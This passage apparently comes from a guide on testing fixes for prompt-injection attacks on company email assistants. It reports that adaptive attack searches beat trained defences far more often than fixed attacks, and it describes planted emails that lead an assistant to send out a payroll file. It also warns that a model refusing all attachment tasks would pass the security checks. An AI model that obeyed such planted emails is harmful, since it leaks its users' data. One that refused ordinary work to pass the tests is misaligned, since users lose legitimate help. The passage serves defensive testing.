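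The computing an attack requires deters some attackers more than others. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of graphics processors. That standard is reasonable for a bank or a government. A small firm whose assistant can only read a public price list might accept such a defence, because few people would run a cluster for a day to break it.

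Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want scientific progress to study narrower problems with formal definitions. A company can narrow its tests in a similar way. For example, it can replace "Can an outsider make the assistant misbehave?", which has no clear answer, with a question that a program can check, such as "Can an outsider's email cause a file to leave the company?"

### Checking a repair

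When a scanner finds a planted email that successfully attacks an assistant, the company has to fix the assistant and then test the fix. It might retrain the model on the email or add a warning to the system prompt. Even if the same email then fails, close variants may still work.

A test with known attacks can be very misleading. Against MetaSecAlign after training, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training gave meaningful protection only if a program kept generating new attacks during the training, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, showed a similar weakness against attacks withheld from its training.

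A more informative check of the email assistant would have four parts:

1. Send the original email many times.
2. Send variants that played no part in the repair. Some should keep the trick and change the wording, and others should pursue the same goal with a different trick.
3. Run a new adaptive search with at least the original budget, and give the attacker a description of the repair.
4. Repeat the assistant's ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses every request involving an attachment would pass the first three tests.

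The search should record how many attempts it needs as well as whether it succeeds. If it needed 13 attempts before the repair and 46 afterwards, the repair slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

Vendors can change a hosted model without notice, and Rando and colleagues note that they may do so to block newly published attacks. If the planted email stops working, the cause could be the company's new system prompt or a change by the vendor. The tester can distinguish between them by trying the email on the old and new versions of the assistant on the same day. If it fails on both, the new system prompt probably did not cause the improvement.

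A repair to the assistant's permissions is easier to verify. Suppose the mail system now blocks attachments to any address that an employee has not approved. The tester can submit a message with an attachment to an unapproved address, without involving the model, and confirm that it is blocked. Another planted email may still cause the assistant to try to send the payroll file, but the mail system will block the message.
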